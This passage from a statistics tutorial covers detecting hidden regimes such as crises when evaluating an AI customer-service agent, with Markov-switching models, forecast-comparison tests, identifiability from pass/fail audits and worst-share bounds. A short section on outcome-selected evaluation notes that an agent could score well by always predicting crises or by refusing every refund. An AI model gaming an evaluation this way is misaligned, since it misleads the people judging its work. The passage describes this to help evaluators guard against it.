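Smoothed probabilities are better for scoring past episodes because they use more evidence. They are the wrong choice for judging an alarm, or an agent that changes its behaviour when an alarm goes off, because they use data that were not available at the time. Filtered probabilities also contain some hindsight if the evaluator estimated the model from the whole record or used revised figures. Since 2005 Hamilton has avoided both problems by publishing an estimate each quarter of whether the US was in recession in the previous quarter, and never revising it. These estimates have closely matched the official dates, but each comes one quarter late.

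### Estimating the model

The example assumed the averages and switching probabilities were known, but an evaluator usually has to estimate them from the same unlabelled record. The denominator in the update step, about 0.0147 for October, is the model's predicted density for October's figure based on the earlier months. Multiplying these densities across all months gives the *likelihood*, and the best estimates of the averages and switching probabilities are the values that make it largest.

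*Expectation-maximisation* is a common way to find these values. The evaluator guesses them, runs the filter and the smoother, and re-estimates each value using the smoothed probabilities as weights. From October to December, the weights are 0.888, 0.980 and 0.981, so the new crisis average from those months alone is 19.7% instead of 22%. The new probability of leaving a crisis is the expected number of exits divided by the expected number of crisis months that are followed by another month in the data. The evaluator repeats these steps with the new values until they stop changing.

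No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may stop at a local peak, where every small change lowers the likelihood even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. Hamilton therefore recommends starting from many different guesses. The estimation examples in *MSTest* (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2024), a guide to software for these models, use thirty.

There is good evidence that the method can recover labels it never used. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets the official dates of US recessions. By those dates, output grew at an average annual rate of 4.5% in expansions, and 95% of expansion quarters were followed by another. Hamilton obtained very similar values from the growth figures alone. Most evaluators have a harder problem. Output growth is close to what economists mean by a recession, while the late-parcel share is only a symptom of the shop's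 crisis. Economists also have 11 postwar US recessions to work with.

### A regime with only one spell

Only the months spent in a regime provide information about its averages and duration. Hamilton thinks the roughly 50 postwar recession quarters are enough to estimate one or two values fairly well, but warns against trying to estimate many more.

A shop that has had only one crisis can estimate the chance of leaving a crisis much less precisely. If the crisis lasted five months, the best estimate of the monthly chance of leaving is one in five, but the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 60%. The average crisis could therefore last anywhere from less than two months to more than 16 years. If the crisis is still going on when the record ends, the best estimate of the chance of leaving is zero.

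A small regime can also make the estimation fail. If each regime has its own standard deviation, the procedure can assign a single odd month to one regime, centre that regime's emission density on the month and shrink its standard deviation towards zero. The likelihood then rises without limit, although the result is useless. Requiring all regimes to share one standard deviation, as the example does, prevents this.

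The shop can bring in outside evidence through a Bayesian prior, which adds imaginary observations to the real ones. Suppose similar shops have recorded 20 months in which a crisis could have ended, and it ended in four of them. If this shop's crisis has continued through five such months, the estimated monthly chance of a crisis ending is 4/25, or 16%, instead of the zero given by the shop's own data. But most of this estimate comes from the other shops, whose crises may be different.

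### How many regimes?

A model with an extra regime always fits the record at least as well as the same model without it, so the evaluator needs to know how much improvement to expect from chance alone. The usual *likelihood-ratio test* doubles the gain in log-likelihood and compares the result with a chi-square distribution, which normally describes how large that doubled gain would be if the extra parameters were useless.

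That comparison is invalid here. If there is only one regime, the two regimes in the larger model have the same emission density, and the probabilities of switching between them do not affect the fit. Estimates of those probabilities therefore do not converge, however much data is collected. The larger model also reduces to one regime when the probability of entering the second is zero. Zero is at the edge of the permitted range, and the chi-square result assumes that the true value lies inside it.

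*Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) identifies a further difficulty with normal curves. Splitting one average into two that are close together changes the fit in nearly the same way as slightly increasing the standard deviation, so the two are hard to tell apart from the data. In the hardest cases, the smallest detectable difference between regimes shrinks with the eighth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

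In *The Likelihood Ratio Test under Nonstandard Conditions*, Hansen (1992) bounded the distribution of the test statistic and applied the method to Hamilton's model of US output. The test could not reject a model with no switching, in which growth depended only on its last four values. Because the method gives only a bound, it can miss real regimes, so this result did not show that US output had none. Hansen did find strong evidence for a different model, in which states occurred independently from one quarter to the next, but such states are not regimes in the sense used here because they don't persist.

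In *Testing for Regime Switching*, Cho and White (2007) dealt with the problem at the edge of the range by ignoring the order of the observations and testing only whether they came from a mixture of two distributions. They used the test to confirm the findings of a classic study of a cartel. But Carter and Steigerwald (2012), in a comment on the paper, showed that ignoring the order can make the estimates converge to the wrong values if each observation also depends on earlier ones. In their reply, Cho and White (2011) accepted the correction and gave conditions under which the test still works.

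Simulation is now the most practical approach. The evaluator fits a one-regime model, uses it to generate, say, 99 artificial records, and fits both the one-regime and two-regime models to each. If adding the second regime improves the fit more on the real record than on any of the artificial ones, the *p*-value is 1%. Kasahara and Shimotsu proved that a version of this method is valid in large samples, including for hidden Markov models. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour developed a stricter version that also works in small samples, though it takes much more computation. When they tried it on data with only one regime, the fitted second regime had a mean well above the data's mean, but almost no chance of lasting beyond one period. The test statistic was 0.0025 and the *p*-value was 0.95.

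Criteria that trade off fit against the number of parameters are quicker, but the popular Schwarz criterion relies on the same theory that fails for the likelihood-ratio test. Hamilton describes an alternative by Smith, Naik and Tsai that heavily penalises regimes with few observations. For 105 months of the shop's data, a model with a second regime would need to raise the log-likelihood by about 5 to be preferred if that regime covered 20 months, and by 16 if it covered five. The criterion is undefined for a regime of four months because its formula divides by zero.

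None of these methods shows whether the regimes matter to the agent. The best two-regime description of the shop's messages might separate summer from winter, even if the agent does equally well in both. The evaluator should check whether the agent's scores differ between the regimes, and whether the conclusions change when a third is added. (Fitting the regimes to the scores in the first place is a separate method.)

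### Change points and clusters

*Change-point detection* looks for dates at which the data changed and treats each stretch between them as a new regime. Hamilton describes a version by Siddhartha Chib that uses a Markov chain that can only move forwards through its states. It suits permanent breaks, such as a new law on returns. It is less suited to recurring crises, because it estimates the second crisis without using data from the first and cannot predict a third.

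A record may need labels for both a permanent change and recurring regimes. For example, swings in US growth became permanently smaller in 1984, while recessions kept recurring. A full model of the four combinations (large or small swings, in or out of recession) needs 12 switching probabilities, but treating the two kinds of change as independent reduces that to four. The same simplification could be used for a shop that has had both a new law and several crises.

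*Clustering* groups similar months without regard to their order. It suits records with gaps, or states that don't persist, but it ignores that crisis months tend to be next to each other. With the shop's emission densities and occupancy, clustering would give a crisis probability of 18% for October, 50% for November and 68% for December, whereas smoothing gives 89%, 98% and 98%. The simplest kind of clustering, which cuts the data at 16%, does worse still. It catches 93% of crisis months, but ordinary months are so much more common that only 41% of the months it labels as crises are crises.

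### Scoring an agent with uncertain labels

Averaging the agent's monthly scores, weighted by each month's crisis probability, estimates its performance in crises without assigning every month to a single regime, but it makes the regimes look too similar. Suppose ten months each have a 90% probability of being a crisis, and 20 months each have a 10% probability. If the probabilities are right and the agent succeeds 70% of the time in crises and 98% otherwise, it will average 72.8% in the first group and 95.2% in the second. The weighted average is (9 × 72.8% + 2 × 95.2%) / 11 = 76.9%, almost seven points too high, because it gives some weight to ordinary months.

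Fitting a straight line to the scores removes this bias. Success falls by 22.4 points as the probability rises from 10% to 90%, or 2.8 points for every ten points of probability. Extending the line gives a success rate of 98% at a probability of 0% and 70% at a probability of 100%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate and the data used to calculate them does not predict the agent's success within a regime. The margin of error should still depend on the number of spells, since 30 months may contain only two or three crises.

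### What wrong labels cost

Many evaluators will have a detector that either flags a month as a crisis or doesn't. Suppose it catches 80% of crisis months and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Given 100 crisis months and 2,000 ordinary ones, it flags 80 crisis months and 100 ordinary months, so only 44% of the flagged months are crises. If the agent succeeds on 70% of requests in crisis months and 98% in ordinary ones, its success rate in the flagged months is 0.444 × 70% + 0.556 × 98% = 85.6%. An evaluator who took the flags at face value would think that the agent fails about one crisis request in seven, when it actually fails three in ten.

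If the evaluator knows the detector's error rates, the true figures can be recovered. Of the 1,920 months without a flag, 20 are crises, or about 1%, and success in them is 97.7%. Writing *c* for success in crises and *o* for success in ordinary months gives two equations:

0.444*c* + 0.556*o* = 85.6%

0.010*c* + 0.990*o* = 97.7%

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.434 × (*o* − *c*) = 12.2 points, so the gap between the regimes is 28 points. Putting that into either equation gives *o* = 98% and *c* = 70%. The correction also magnifies noise, turning an error of one point in the success rate for flagged months into an error of 2.3 points in the estimate for crises.

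The two error rates are not equally important. Success in crises can also be written as

*c* = (flagged successes − 0.05 × all successes) / (flagged months − 0.05 × all months)

where successes are monthly success rates added up. The 80% doesn't appear, because the formula only has to remove the ordinary months that the detector flagged by mistake. This is convenient for the shop, which has plenty of ordinary months in which to measure false flags and few crises in which to measure the share caught. But the false-flag rate has to be accurate. If it were really 3% and the evaluator used 5%, the formula would give 38% instead of 70%.

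The correction also assumes that the crisis months the detector catches are typical of all crisis months, which is often untrue. The filter was slow to flag October, and other detectors are likely to miss the first month of a crisis too. Since crises last five months on average, a detector that missed every first month and caught all the others would catch 80% of crisis months. The rulebook agent succeeds 78% of the time in first months and 68% in later ones, so its corrected estimate would be about 68%, close to the true 70%. The precedent agent succeeds 70% of the time in first months and 95% in later ones, so its corrected estimate would be 95%, compared with a true average of 90%. Smoothed probabilities reduce this error because they use later data, which can reveal the first month of a crisis. Calendar labels, such as calling a whole year a falling market, increase the error.

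### Choosing hard periods by their outcomes

Some evaluators skip the detector and pick out the periods that turned out badly, which can reverse the ranking of two systems. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with simulated forecasts. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could. They compared a skilled forecaster with one who always predicted the long-run average of zero, and with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the skilled forecast. The table shows each forecaster's mean squared error (lower is better).

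| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best on the highest outcomes. In most outcomes in the top 5%, the unpredictable part happened to be large. When the outcome is 2, the skilled forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The extremist loses this advantage when outcomes are easy to predict, because a skilled forecaster then predicts most of the extremes.

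If people check forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is to always predict one. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Reporting the disasters and the other cases separately doesn't solve it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that merely sorting forecasts by what happened afterwards biases the evaluation.

Scoring an agent only on months that turned out to be crises can reward it for always expecting one. Suppose an agent decides each month whether a shop should book standby staff for the next. An agent that always books them makes the right decision for every crisis month but wastes money in the other 95%. Using smoothed probabilities to select the crisis months doesn't help, because those probabilities also depend on what happened later. Smoothed probabilities are safer for evaluating an agent that only settles current requests,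 provided the evaluator chose the label without looking at the agent's successes. But even that agent could score well on claims that turned out to be fraudulent by refusing every refund.

One remedy is to choose periods using only information available beforehand, such as a strike notice from the carrier or the predicted probability of a crisis. The standby agent then faces some months in which the crisis came and some in which it didn't, and needless bookings count against it. But this method leaves out surprises. October had a predicted probability of only 2.6%, so a test restricted to months with a high predicted probability would miss the start of this crisis. Surprises therefore need a separate test of how the agent copes with sudden changes.

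If the agent gives probabilities, the evaluator can keep every case and use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they really believe. The simplest is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if a crisis happens and 0 if it doesn't. In crisis months alone, a forecaster who always says 100% has a penalty of 0, and one who always says 4.8% has a penalty of 0.91. Over all months, the first forecaster does much worse, with an average penalty of 0.95 compared with 0.045 for the second.

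For forecasts of a quantity, such as next month's number of late parcels, a *threshold-weighted* score emphasises extremes without discarding the other cases. It calculates the squared error of the forecast probability of staying below each possible threshold, then adds up the errors with more weight on high thresholds. A forecaster who wrongly predicts very many late parcels is therefore penalised even in a quiet month. When Lerch and colleagues counted only thresholds in the range of the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecaster's penalty was 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the skilled forecaster and 0.019 for the one who always gave the long-run distribution.

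The last two penalties are so close that it would take a lot of data to tell those forecasters apart. In one set of simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores were often worse at identifying the better forecast than a test based on an ordinary logarithmic score. Weighting is useful when errors about extremes have worse consequences, but it can't make up for a record with few extremes.

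## Finding regimes in the agent's own scores

An evaluator can also look for regimes in the agent's scores. This requires no data about carriers or customers, so it can reveal a bad period whose cause nobody thought to measure. But scores also change for reasons unrelated to the environment, and a single pass or fail provides very little information.

### Why scores and surroundings can disagree

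The precedent agent trails the rulebook agent until the second month of a crisis, when it pulls ahead. Someone who watched only the gap between their scores would see the lead change then, although the late-parcel data would show that the crisis began a month earlier. A wave of late parcels could also leave both agents' scores unchanged if the extra claims were easy.

Economists have found the same mismatch in forecasting. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021), a survey, shows that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. In one example, the outcome equals a coefficient times a predictor, plus noise, and the forecaster always predicts zero. The expected squared error is the coefficient squared times the predictor's variance, plus the variance of the noise. With invented values of 1, 1 and 4, that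 is 5. If the coefficient doubles and the noise variance falls to 1, the error is still 5, even though the relationship has changed. If instead only the predictor's variance changes, from 1 to 5, the error rises to 9.

Rossi therefore advises people who care about performance to test performance directly. A shop can't be sure whether its agent has got worse just by checking the parcel data for a clear break.

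### Testing the average difference

Most of these tests start from the *loss difference*, which is one system's loss minus another's on the same case, tracked over time. Each month, the shop could subtract the precedent agent's failure rate from the rulebook agent's on the same requests, so that a positive difference favours the precedent agent. The difference averages −2 points in ordinary months and +20 in crises.

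The *Diebold–Mariano test* of 1995 asks whether the average loss difference is zero. Its statistic is

DM = √*T* × (average loss difference) / *σ*

where *T* is the number of periods and *σ*² is an estimate of the long-run variance. This adds the covariances between nearby periods to the ordinary variance, because neighbouring months partly repeat each other's evidence. If the two systems are equally good, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution in a long record, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

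In 2006 Giacomini and White showed that the same statistic can compare whole forecasting methods, including the errors from re-estimating a model on a limited stretch of recent data. They also proposed a conditional version, which tests whether information available beforehand, such as a business-cycle indicator, predicts which method will do better. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (2020) examines whether this stricter kind of equal accuracy is meaningful to test. It shows that loss differences can be substantially autocorrelated, and that the Giacomini–White test's false-alarm rate can then be far from the intended one when the test is used to compare average losses.

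Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that the Diebold–Mariano test loses power as autocorrelation rises. Once autocorrelation is strong enough, the test also rejects equal accuracy when two forecasts are equally accurate. The test can have more trouble distinguishing a good forecast from a poor benchmark than from a decent one, because a poor benchmark's errors tend to persist. When they compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the test found no significant difference at short horizons, although the constant was less accurate.

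Even a perfect test of the average would miss some regimes. If one month in 11 were a crisis, the average difference between the two agents would be zero however long the record was, but the shop would still do better to use one agent in ordinary months and the other in crises.

### Rolling windows and brief crises

The *fluctuation test*, which Giacomini and Rossi published in 2010, calculates a similar statistic in a window that moves through the record and keeps the value furthest from zero. Because the largest of many values is often high by chance, the test uses a higher cutoff than 1.96. It works well when an advantage lasts for years. Over the whole record since 1973, a model based on interest rates predicted the pound-dollar exchange rate slightly worse than the assumption of no change. Using the fluctuation test, Rossi found that the model had been better in the mid-1980s and then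 lost its advantage.

The test has more trouble with short crises. Suppose the shop has 110 months of scores, including a five-month crisis. In a 33-month window that contains the whole crisis, the average loss difference is only 1.3 points, because the window also includes 28 ordinary months. In an 11-month window, the average is 8 points, but Giacomini and Rossi's simulations found that very short windows produce too many false alarms.

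A large shock can escape detection because it raises the standard error as well as the average. Suppose the loss difference is near zero in every period except one, where it equals *D*. Over *T* periods, the average is *D*/*T* and the standard deviation is about *D*/√*T*. Dividing the standard deviation by √*T* gives a standard error of about *D*/*T*, so the test statistic is about 1, which is not significant however large *D* is. The result is similar for a single crisis lasting several months, once the standard error allows for correlation between months.

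Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, proved this result for the Diebold–Mariano test and argued that the fluctuation test behaves similarly. They compared professional forecasters' estimates of current US output growth with a naive benchmark, and both tests favoured the professionals only when the sample left out the Covid-19 period. If the date of the shock is known, they suggest checking whether that period's squared deviation from the average is larger than 95% of those in normal periods, and they recommend leaving such periods out of the main comparison. Leaving them out makes sense for judging ordinary performance, but an evaluator should then report the crisis separately, since it may be what matters most in the record.

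### Fossati's test for regimes that recur

Fossati (2018), in *A Test for State-Dependent Predictive Ability based on a Markov-Switching Framework*, designed a test for advantages that are short but come back. It fits a two-state Markov chain to the loss differences without being told when either state occurred:

Δ*L*ₜ = *μ*(*s*ₜ) + *σ*(*s*ₜ) × *u*ₜ

Here Δ*L*ₜ is the loss difference in period *t*, *s*ₜ is the hidden state (0 or 1), and *u*ₜ is noise with an average of zero. Each state has its own mean, standard deviation, and probability of continuing into the next period. Fossati estimates these six values by maximum likelihood with the Hamilton filter.

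The main null hypothesis is that the two systems are equally good in both states, so *μ*₀ = *μ*₁ = 0. A weaker one, *μ*₀ = *μ*₁, allows one system to be better as long as its advantage is constant. The test uses a *Wald statistic*, which measures how far the estimates are from the null hypothesis relative to their uncertainty. For the weaker hypothesis it is

Wald = (*μ*₀ − *μ*₁)² / (estimated variance of *μ*₀ − *μ*₁)

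with the estimated means in place of the true ones, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the main hypothesis, if the errors in the two estimated means are uncorrelated, the statistic is the sum of each mean's squared ratio to its standard error, and the cutoff is 5.99. The standard errors have to allow for autocorrelation.

These cutoffs assume that the states have different standard deviations, so they remain distinguishable even when their means are equal. If the standard deviations are equal too, the test has the same problem as the likelihood-ratio test for the number of regimes.

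Fossati illustrated the need for the test with a simulation based on the dates of US recessions over 224 quarters. The simulated outcome averaged zero in expansions and −2 in recessions. One model always predicted zero. The other used a noisy recession indicator, with its coefficient estimated from the previous 100 quarters, which left 124 quarters for comparing the models. Positive loss differences favour the model with the indicator.

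| | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of quarters | 124 | 110 | 14 |
| Average loss difference | 0.09 | −0.18 | 2.22 |
| Giacomini–White statistic | 1.06 | −3.81 | 7.10 |

The two models look equally good over all quarters. The fluctuation test also did not detect the difference. Its statistic was 2.70 for a window covering 10% of the quarters, below the cutoff of 3.39, and 2.57 for a window covering 30%, below the cutoff of 3.01. Splitting the record by recession dates makes the difference obvious, but an evaluator facing a hidden regime has no such dates.

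When Fossati repeated this kind of simulation 1,000 times with a range of effect sizes, the test of the average and the rolling test had essentially no power, while his test could still detect the advantage. It also did better than the others when the states were artificial and lasted ten and four quarters on average. When one model was better by a constant amount, his test did about as well as the rolling test but worse than the test of the average, so it isn't a good replacement for that simpler test when there are no regimes.

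A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. Fossati's test gave false alarms in 3% to 6% of simulated records with at least 74 quarters to compare, but in 8% to 12% of those with 50. A shop with 24 months of scores has far fewer periods to compare.

### What four quarters can prove

Fossati then applied the test to real forecasts of US output growth from 1987 to 2010. One model used only past growth, and the other added an index of economic activity and an estimated probability of recession. The test of the average found no significant difference over the 96 quarters. The fluctuation test found one only when it used its shortest window, which is prone to false alarms. Fossati's test gave a statistic of 16.48, well above the cutoff of 5.99.

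In one state, the average loss difference was 24.72 in the rival's favour, with a standard error of 6.10. In the other it was −0.06, with a standard error of 0.42. The first state had a 0.48 chance of continuing from one quarter to the next, so it lasted about two quarters on average, while the second had a 0.98 chance and lasted about 50. Squaring 24.72/6.10 gives 16.4, so nearly all the evidence against equality comes from the first state.

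That state covers only four quarters, in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09. The rival had no such advantage in the 2001 recession. Its average advantage over all 14 recession quarters was 8.0, a third of its advantage in the state the test found. The performance regime therefore doesn't match the official recessions or any other label a forecaster could have looked up.

Four quarters from two recessions are also very little evidence about the next recession. The Wald test's cutoff comes from large-sample theory, which is unreliable when one state has so few observations. The estimate of 24.72 is probably too high, because the model assigned quarters to the state partly for their large loss differences. Sorting scores this way produces a gap even when they vary only by chance. If they vary normally around a constant average, the better half of the months will average 1.6 standard deviations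 more than the worse half.

An evaluator with many requests per month can reduce this bias by splitting each month's requests into two random halves, using the first to identify the month's regime and the second to measure the agent's success. A month that looks bad by luck in the first half will usually look normal in the second. This stops luck within a month from exaggerating the difference between regimes, but it doesn't add any crises to the record.

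### Tying the switch to something observable

Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, warn that tests for Markov switching can falsely detect a regime when the data have an unusual distribution. Squared errors are often small but occasionally very large. A mixture of two normal curves fits such data better than a single one, so a test that assumes normal data may find two states where there is only one. Fossati's test has some protection, because a state in which loss differences are only more variable does not violate his null hypothesis. But the test could still detect a false regime if the rare large values all favour one system.

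Their alternative links the switch to a variable that the evaluator can observe:

Δ*L* = *μ* + *θ* × (1 if *S* ≥ *γ*, otherwise 0) + noise

*S* might be economic growth or the shop's late-parcel share. The average loss difference is *μ* when *S* is below the threshold *γ*, and *μ* + *θ* when *S* is at or above *γ*. The null hypothesis is that *μ* and *θ* are both zero. The evaluator doesn't need to know *γ*, because the test tries each value between the 15th and 85th percentiles of *S*, calculates a Wald statistic for each, and takes their average or maximum. The usual cutoffs don't apply because *γ* has no effect when *θ* is zero, so the test uses simulated ones.

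In simulations where one model's advantage above the threshold cancelled the other's below it, the average and rolling tests found a difference no more often than chance. The threshold test found it more reliably as the effect grew or the record got longer. The averaging version gave false alarms about 7% of the time instead of 5% with 100 observations, and about 10% with 50.

Odendahl and colleagues first applied the test to the US equity premium from 1966 to 2011. They compared the historical average with forecasts based on seven financial variables, using monthly estimates of output growth as *S*. The test rejected equal accuracy for one variable, the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates). The estimated threshold was slightly below average growth. When growth was below the threshold, the term-spread forecasts had a mean squared error about 5% lower than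 the historical average's, and in the other months it was about 4% higher. Splitting the record by official recession dates would have put 148 low-growth months in the wrong group because they fell outside recessions.

The *p*-values for the term spread were between 0.02 and 0.03, while the test of the average gave 0.57. Even with no real effects, seven independent tests would have a 13% chance of producing at least one *p*-value of 0.02 or less. Other studies have linked the term spread to returns in recessions, which makes the result more believable. But Harvey and colleagues tried to detect predictable periods as they happened and found none for the term spread.

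The second application covered US industrial production, with 587 monthly forecasts up to 2019. It compared a model using only past production with models that each added one of eight other variables. *S* was an index of financial conditions, where zero is average and higher values mean tighter credit. The test rejected equality for three of the eight variables.

| Added variable | Threshold | Months at or above it | Change in error below it | Change in error at or above it |
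|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job vacancies per unemployed person | −0.05 | 36% | +9% | −6% |
| New orders for durable goods | 0.77 | 16% | +10% | −3% |
| Consumer credit | 0.14 | 29% | +5% | −0.4% |

Vacancies and new orders helped when credit was tight and did harm otherwise. For consumer credit, the loss differences show no clear switch, because the simpler model was better on average in both states, though significantly only below the threshold. So a rejection alone doesn't prove that there are regimes, and the evaluator has to look at the estimates.

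The results for new orders also show why it helps to estimate the threshold. Splitting the record at zero, the natural choice, gave a statistic of 0.26 for months of tight credit, while splitting it at the estimated threshold of 0.77 gave 2.17. The second statistic overstates the model's performance because 0.77 was selected for its good fit, so it needs a cutoff higher than 1.96.

A shop could act on a threshold test by switching agents when the late-parcel share crosses the threshold, which it can't do with a hidden state that it recognises only afterwards. But crises take up less than 5% of its months, and the standard search stops at the 85th percentile. The 15% of months with the highest late-parcel share would contain about two ordinary months for every crisis month, so the precedent agent's average advantage there would be at most 5 points instead of 20. The shop would have to search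 higher thresholds, where it would have very few months to compare.

### When a score is only a pass or a fail

A shop that scores 2,000 requests a month can treat each month's success rate as a nearly continuous number. The standard error is 0.3 points at a success rate of 98% and 1.0 point at 70%, so the model should let the two states have different variances, as Fossati's does. Many evaluators have much less data. If a person must check every decision by hand, the shop might audit only a few requests a month.

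Suppose the shop audits one request in each of many months, and the months are far enough apart to be independent. Each audit is a pass or a fail, so the shop can learn only the overall failure rate, 3.3%. This could come from a 30% failure rate in one month out of 21 and 2% in the rest, or from a constant rate of 3.3%. Both produce the same distribution of results, so the shop could never distinguish them with more audits of this kind.

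Auditing several requests from the same month helps, because a crisis makes them likely to fail together. The table gives the chance of failure under three explanations.

| Explanation | One request fails | Two out of two fail | Three out of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% in every month | 3.3% | 0.11% | 0.004% |
| 14% in five months out of 21, otherwise 0% | 3.3% | 0.47% | 0.065% |
| 30% in one month out of 21, otherwise 2% | 3.3% | 0.47% | 0.129% |

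Pairs rule out the constant rate but can't separate the other two explanations. Triples can. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the exact chances in a row of the table, the two failure rates add up to

(*m*₃ − *m*₁*m*₂) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁²)

For the last row, the two rates sum to 0.32. Multiplying that sum by *m*₁ and subtracting *m*₂ gives their product, 0.006, so the rates must be 0.30 and 0.02. The share of crisis months can then be calculated from the overall failure rate.

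Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its values. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) proves that 2*m* − 1 results per group are enough to identify *m* regimes, whatever kind of data each regime produces, so three results are enough for two regimes and seven for four. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, show that fewer can be enough if the regimes' distributions differ in more ways. For example, an auditor who recorded four outcomes (correct, wrongly refunded, wrongly refused or passed to staff) could usually identify four regimes from three requests a month instead of seven.

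The requests in a group must be independent within a regime, so the shop should draw three different requests at random from the same month. If it ran the agent three times on one request instead, a confusing request might fail every time even in an ordinary month, and the shop would mistake hard requests for bad months.

Different tests can also serve as a group. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) proved that three pass/fail tests are enough to identify two regimes, and five are enough for four, if the tests' results are independent within each regime. Their result is *generic*, meaning it can fail only for exceptional combinations of values, such as equal success rates in both regimes. They assume the number of regimes is known. The evaluator also has to label the regimes, because the data don't show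 which one is the crisis.

When regimes persist, results from consecutive months can take the place of repeated tests. If the shop audits one request every month, a failure in a crisis month is likely to come shortly before or after another. Consecutive months would both have failures in about one in 255 pairs, compared with one in 900 if the failure rate were constant. Allman and colleagues proved that the joint distribution of three consecutive pass/fail results generically identifies a two-state hidden Markov model. Three states require five consecutive pass/fail results, or three consecutive results with three possible values each. Comparing two agents on each request gives three possible values, since either agent may do better or they may tie.

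### From unlimited data to a real record

Even if the regimes are identifiable, the shop could still have to wait a long time to find them. With three audits a month, all three would fail in the same month only about once in 64 years. If the shop audited 30 requests a month, five or more would fail in 97% of crisis months but in only about one in 3,000 ordinary months, so it could recognise most crisis months individually. It would still have to wait for enough separate crises to learn how they vary.

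Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, worked out how the amount of data needed grows in hard cases, for two states and results that fall into categories such as pass and fail. To learn the success rates well enough to tell them apart, the number of results must be large compared with

1 / (*δ*² × *ε*⁴ × *ζ*⁶)

where *δ* is the smaller of the two switching probabilities, *ε* is the correlation between one period's state and the next, and *ζ* measures the difference between the regimes' results. In the worst case, halving the switching probability multiplies the data needed by 4, halving the correlation by 16, and halving the difference in success rates by 64. An agent whose success falls from 98% to 84% in a crisis could therefore need 64 times as many results as one whose success falls to 70%, if the shop has only one result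 per period.

### Upgrades and changes in the work

A model fitted to scores can't distinguish a change in the environment from a change in the agent. Suppose the vendor releases an upgrade in March that lowers success from 98% to 93%, and withdraws it in June. The scores show a three-month spell with a clear start and end, and a two-state model will fit it very well. The model will also predict that the spell will return, which makes no sense if the vendor has fixed the fault. If the vendor never withdraws the upgrade, Fossati's equation fits that too, with a probability of 1 of staying in the new state.

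The shop should therefore record which version of the agent handled each request and any change to its instructions or tools. It can also run an unchanged copy of the old version on the same requests. If only the new version's success falls, the upgrade is the likely cause. If both fall, the cause is probably in the requests or the environment. The evaluator needs to look at each version's own scores, because an equal fall in both cancels out in the loss difference. For the same reason, comparing two agents can't reveal a crisis that harms them equally.

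Changes in the mix of tasks can also look like regimes. Suppose the agent succeeds on 98% of ordinary returns but only 80% of gift returns without a receipt. If these gift returns rise from 5% of requests to 25% after Christmas, overall success falls from 97.1% to 93.5%, although the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. Recalculating January's score with gift returns at their usual 5% brings it back to 97.1%.

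That adjustment can hide a real problem if the environment caused the change in the mix. A carrier's failure brings more late-parcel claims, and if the agent handles those badly, the extra failures are part of the harm the crisis does to the shop. The score with the actual mix is the right one for deciding how many staff to have on standby. Before developers try to fix the agent, they need the score with a fixed mix to see whether it has become worse at the same work.

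## Bounding performance on the worst share of cases

An evaluator who can't tell when a regime began or ended can still bound how badly the agent did in it. If a crisis made up at least 5% of a record, the agent's average in that crisis can't have been worse than its average on the 5% of cases where it did worst. The evaluator can calculate that second average without dating or labelling the crisis, provided the record describes each case well enough.

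### The worst-served 5%

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines worst-share performance and shows how to estimate it. The evaluator first chooses *attributes*, which are facts recorded about each case, such as the type of request or the share of parcels that arrived late that day. The *conditional risk* of a case is the expected loss over all cases with the same attributes. If every case is a pass or a fail, this is their failure rate. *Worst-share performance* is the highest average conditional risk in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share *α* of the data. The subpopulation doesn't have to be a natural group, so it could be all the late-parcel claims plus half the gift returns.

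Suppose an agent at another shop fails on 2% of routine requests, 10% of gift returns and 60% of claims involving a bankrupt carrier. These make up 90%, 8% and 2% of requests, so the agent fails on 3.8% overall. The worst subpopulation of 5% contains all the bankrupt-carrier claims, and gift returns fill the other three points:

(2 × 60% + 3 × 10%) / 5 = 30%

Replacing any of these requests with a routine one would lower the average. Making the subpopulation larger would also lower it, because only gift returns and routine requests are left to add. The worst subpopulation therefore always consists of the cases with the highest conditional risk, and worst-share performance is the average of their conditional risks. In finance, the average of the worst share of outcomes is called *conditional value-at-risk*.

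The same number comes from a formula that never mentions subpopulations:

worst-share loss = minimum over *η* of [*η* + (1/*α*) × average of (conditional risk − *η*)₊]

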